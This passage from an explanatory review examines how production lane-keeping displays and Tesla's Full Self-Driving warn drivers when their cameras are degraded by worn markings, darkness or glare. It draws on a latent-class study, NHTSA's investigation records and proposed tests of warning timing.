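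Tests with a small car also cannot answer the question for a full-size one, whose camera sits behind a windscreen and whose headlights must reach much further. Pahk and colleagues had most of what a full-size test needs: a real car, a copy of its test circuit in CARLA, and lane-keeping software that could drive both the real and the simulated car. They would have had to repeat their laps at measured light levels, on measured lane markings, and compare the real car's failures with those of the simulated one.

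## What production cars show on poor markings and in glare

Two recent sets of records describe how production cars handle worn lane markings and glare. One covers lane keeping assist on difficult roads, and the other covers Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust. Both concern whether the car warns the driver when its camera can no longer see well enough.

### Checking a dashboard symbol without a ground truth

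A symbol on the dashboard shows whether lane keeping assist has detected the lane lines. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, examined this symbol in 13 production models: eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. They analysed about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of driving from a dataset deliberately focused on difficult conditions.

Nobody can say for each second of such a recording whether a camera should have been able to detect the lines, so the researchers compared three signals. The first is the displayed status, read from the car's internal data network. The second is the confidence of openpilot's vision model, which processed video of the same road from its own windscreen camera. They counted a confidence below 0.5 as low. The third is a hard steering input by the driver within the next three seconds.

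A latent-class model treats these signals as three imperfect tests for a hidden state, here called "degraded", in which the lines are hard to perceive. Medical researchers use the same method when they have several diagnostic tests and no perfect one. Let π be the share of degraded seconds, *p* the chance that a signal gives a warning in a degraded second, and *q* the chance that it does so in any other second. The probability that all three warn at once is

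π × *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + (1 − π) × *q*₁*q*₂*q*₃

Similar formulas cover the other seven combinations of warnings and silence. The program searches for the values that best match how often each combination occurred. It estimated that 13% of the seconds were degraded.

| Signal | Warns in degraded seconds | Warns in other seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed status | 47% | 16% |
| Low openpilot confidence | 80% | 1% |
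| Hard steering by the driver | 29% | 6% |

The display therefore flagged fewer than half of the degraded seconds (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%). The figures by make were 46% for Toyota and Lexus, 44% for Hyundai and 79% for Honda. These figures don't rank the makes fairly, because Honda's comes from a single model with 80 one-minute clips and cars of different makes drove on different roads.

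These estimates depend heavily on openpilot. The values in the table imply an 85% chance that a one-second interval was degraded if only openpilot warns, but a 6% chance if only the display does. In a direct count, the display reported a lost lane in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds when openpilot's confidence was low, or 45%, which is almost the same as the model's result. When a car's own camera still detects a line that openpilot has lost, the model will usually count a correct display as a miss.

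### If the errors are not independent

The model assumes that the three signals' errors are independent once the hidden state is known. This is probably false for two cameras facing the same road, because a scene that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Since the model treats agreement between the cameras as a sign of accuracy, their shared errors make the display look better than it is.

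Three signals provide too little data to measure this effect. The shares of their eight combinations add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, and the model already has seven unknowns. Yang and colleagues instead repeated the calculation with the correlation between the display's and openpilot's errors set at 25%, 50% and 100% of its maximum. The display's 47% fell to 42%, 39% and 45%, and Honda's 79% fell to between 58% and 75%.

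They did not test the link between openpilot and the driver's steering, which may matter more. In a sharp bend the driver has to steer hard however clear the lines are, and openpilot's confidence also tends to be lower in bends and at low speed. The model can therefore treat hard steering and low confidence as two independent signs of poor visibility, even when the bend explains both. Sharp turns account for about 55% of the seconds in which openpilot's confidence was low and the display still reported a detected lane. The 47% therefore applies to difficult driving in general and shouldn't be used as a detection rate for worn paint or darkness.

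### Faded, low-contrast and covered lines

The researchers also measured how road conditions changed the display. The odds of a "not detected" report are its probability divided by the probability of a "detected" report. An odds ratio of 2 means that a condition doubles those odds, which would, for example, raise the share of "not detected" reports from 20% to 33%. The first three rows of the table each compare a condition with clear markings, and the last compares night with day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

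| Condition | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded | 0.99 | 0.55 | 2.11* | 2.60* |
| Low contrast | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.92* |
| Occluded (partly covered) | 1.94 | 3.54* | 1.54 | 0.38* |
| Night | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16* | 0.02* |

On faded lines, the share of "not detected" seconds rose from 14% to 23% for Hyundai and from 5% to 9% for Honda, but fell from 31% to 21% for Toyota and Lexus. These changes offset each other, so fading appears to have no effect in the average across all cars.

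The Toyota result does not mean that faded lines are easier to see. The share of time without a detection depends on how often the display loses the lane and how quickly it recovers:

share = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

On clear lines, a share of 31% means the loss rate was 0.45 times the recovery rate. On faded lines, losses were 0.95 times as frequent and recovery was 1.57 times as fast, so the ratio becomes 0.45 × 0.95 / 1.57 = 0.27, which gives a share of 21%. The faster recovery was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

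Hyundai's losses lasted longer on faded lines, with a median of 14 seconds instead of 5. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 310 metres in 14 seconds. A simulation that removes lane lines at random needs this kind of figure. The true durations are longer still, because 63% of Hyundai's losses on faded lines were still under way when the clip ended.

Cars from all three makes had fewer reported detection losses at night. This is plausible, since den Otter's test cars detected every line in complete darkness. But Honda's night figure depends on one "not detected" second out of 1,475. The study has no separate result for glare, so it does not show how these displays respond to a low sun.

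### When the display stays silent

Openpilot's confidence often stayed low for two seconds or more. In half of these episodes, the display never showed a lost lane (50% for Toyota and Lexus, 54% for Hyundai and 10% for Honda). In the rest, the median delay before it did so was one second for Honda and zero for the other makes. The researchers conclude that the display either shows the problem at once or not at all. However, a delay of zero can also mean that the display already read "not detected" before the episode began. This would happen often in the Toyota and Lexus cars, whose displays showed a lost lane in about a quarter of the seconds that were not degraded.

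Yang and colleagues call a second of driving "silent" if the display shows a detected lane while openpilot's confidence is low. In 78% of silent seconds the driver was steering, usually through a sharp turn. In the other 22%, about 48 seconds in every hour of driving, the driver applied little steering torque and let the system keep the car in its lane.

The car's position in the lane varied more in the three seconds after each of those seconds. The median standard deviation was 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 centimetres when openpilot was confident. The driver was not steering in either case. After adjustment for speed, cornering and vehicle model, the difference was 5.4 centimetres, or about 60%.

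Part of this increase may be measurement error, because openpilot also supplied the lane position. If the true variation were 9 centimetres and openpilot's readings added random noise of 11 centimetres, the measured variation would be √(9² + 11²), or about 14 centimetres, nearly 60% more without any extra movement of the car. The researchers reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable. But openpilot was, by definition, unsure during silent seconds, so its readings then may be noisy even on clear markings. The researchers suggest that future work use precise satellite positioning and a detailed lane map, which would settle whether the car moved more.

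### The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, software meant to alert the driver when the cameras' view is too poor.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA closed this first stage and opened the next, an engineering analysis, in two documents of the same date, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

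| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports it to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts to develop an update to the detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation: 2.4 million vehicles, four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA opens the engineering analysis: 3.2 million vehicles, nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
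| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA extends the deadline for eight of them to 23 September |

The extension appears in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) still described the engineering analysis as active. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, which are not among the nine.

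Accounts of the injuries differ. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports one fatal crash and two others with injuries. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person and one death. Two injury crashes besides the fatal one would have injured at least two people, so the fatal crash is probably one of the table's two injury incidents. The best-supported total is one person killed and one injured, in separate crashes.

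### What NHTSA found and what it alleges

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers that happened in similar conditions, with late or missing alerts. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

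These findings concern individual crashes. The engineering analysis is meant to test whether the detector has a safety defect, which is still only an allegation. The nine crashes also do not establish how often the detector fails, because the agency has not published the number of drives on which FSD encountered glare and warned in time. There may have been more than nine such crashes, since Tesla said gaps in its data prevented it from identifying them consistently.

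NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) narrowed this to a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Both letters exclude conditions the car can clear, and give darkness that headlights can overcome as a possible example, so the inquiry offers little evidence about ordinary night driving.

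Tesla estimated that its updated detector, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, but its concerns already covered the updated version. According to the July letter, a 2024 update also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could more easily miss a silent alert, and the agency asked Tesla to explain the change.

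### Tesla's position

Most of Tesla's answers are not public. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that disclosure would help competitors. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description. If the term means that FSD uses sensor values before normal image processing, this method could preserve detail that the processing discards, but it could not recover pixels that glare has saturated. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

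Tesla also points to its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures combine all weather and light, so FSD could have a good average and still perform badly in glare. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, handles speed better in bad weather. Better driving in bad weather would reduce the need for warnings, but it would not show that the warnings come earlier.

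### Testing whether a system notices, and how early

A car that can no longer detect the road may still avoid a crash if it slows down or alerts the driver early enough, so the time of the alert is a useful test result in itself. NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise the problem after an obscured area comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asked how often the detector misses poor visibility or falsely reports it.

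Suppose two systems drive at 100 km/h towards a stopped lorry hidden by glare:

| Event | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Glare starts to hide the road | 0 s | 0 s |
| System alerts the driver | 1 s | 5.5 s |
| Car reaches the lorry if nobody brakes | 6 s | 6 s |
| Warning time | 5 s | 0.5 s |

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.5 seconds at its original speed. System A's driver can stop, but System B's driver doesn't have time to reach the brake. A simulated test that leaves out the driver and counts only collisions would give both systems the same result.

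Some earlier tests measure part of this ability. Tao and colleagues estimate reliability, Mammen and colleagues score uncertainty under glare, and *Mind the Gap!* also measures uncertainty. None of these tests gives the time between a warning and a crash. Yang and colleagues also cite monitors that predict a driving system's misbehaviour from its confidence, but note that researchers have assessed such methods on research and prototype systems.

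Measuring warning time requires a closed-loop test in which visibility worsens during the drive. A filter applied to every frame at constant strength gives no starting point for measuring the delay. In a simulator, the tester knows when the glare began, where the lane is and when the car's estimate of it became wrong, information that the road recordings lack. Because a system that warned constantly would never warn late, the test also needs runs in clear conditions to count false alarms.

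A monitor could detect a uniform darkening filter from the image's average brightness alone, without checking whether the road is visible. Low sun may hide only the part of the road that contains the next vehicle and leave the rest of the image clear. A test of the monitor therefore needs glare that grows and moves as the car turns, at strengths ranging from too weak to hide the road ahead to strong enough to hide it.
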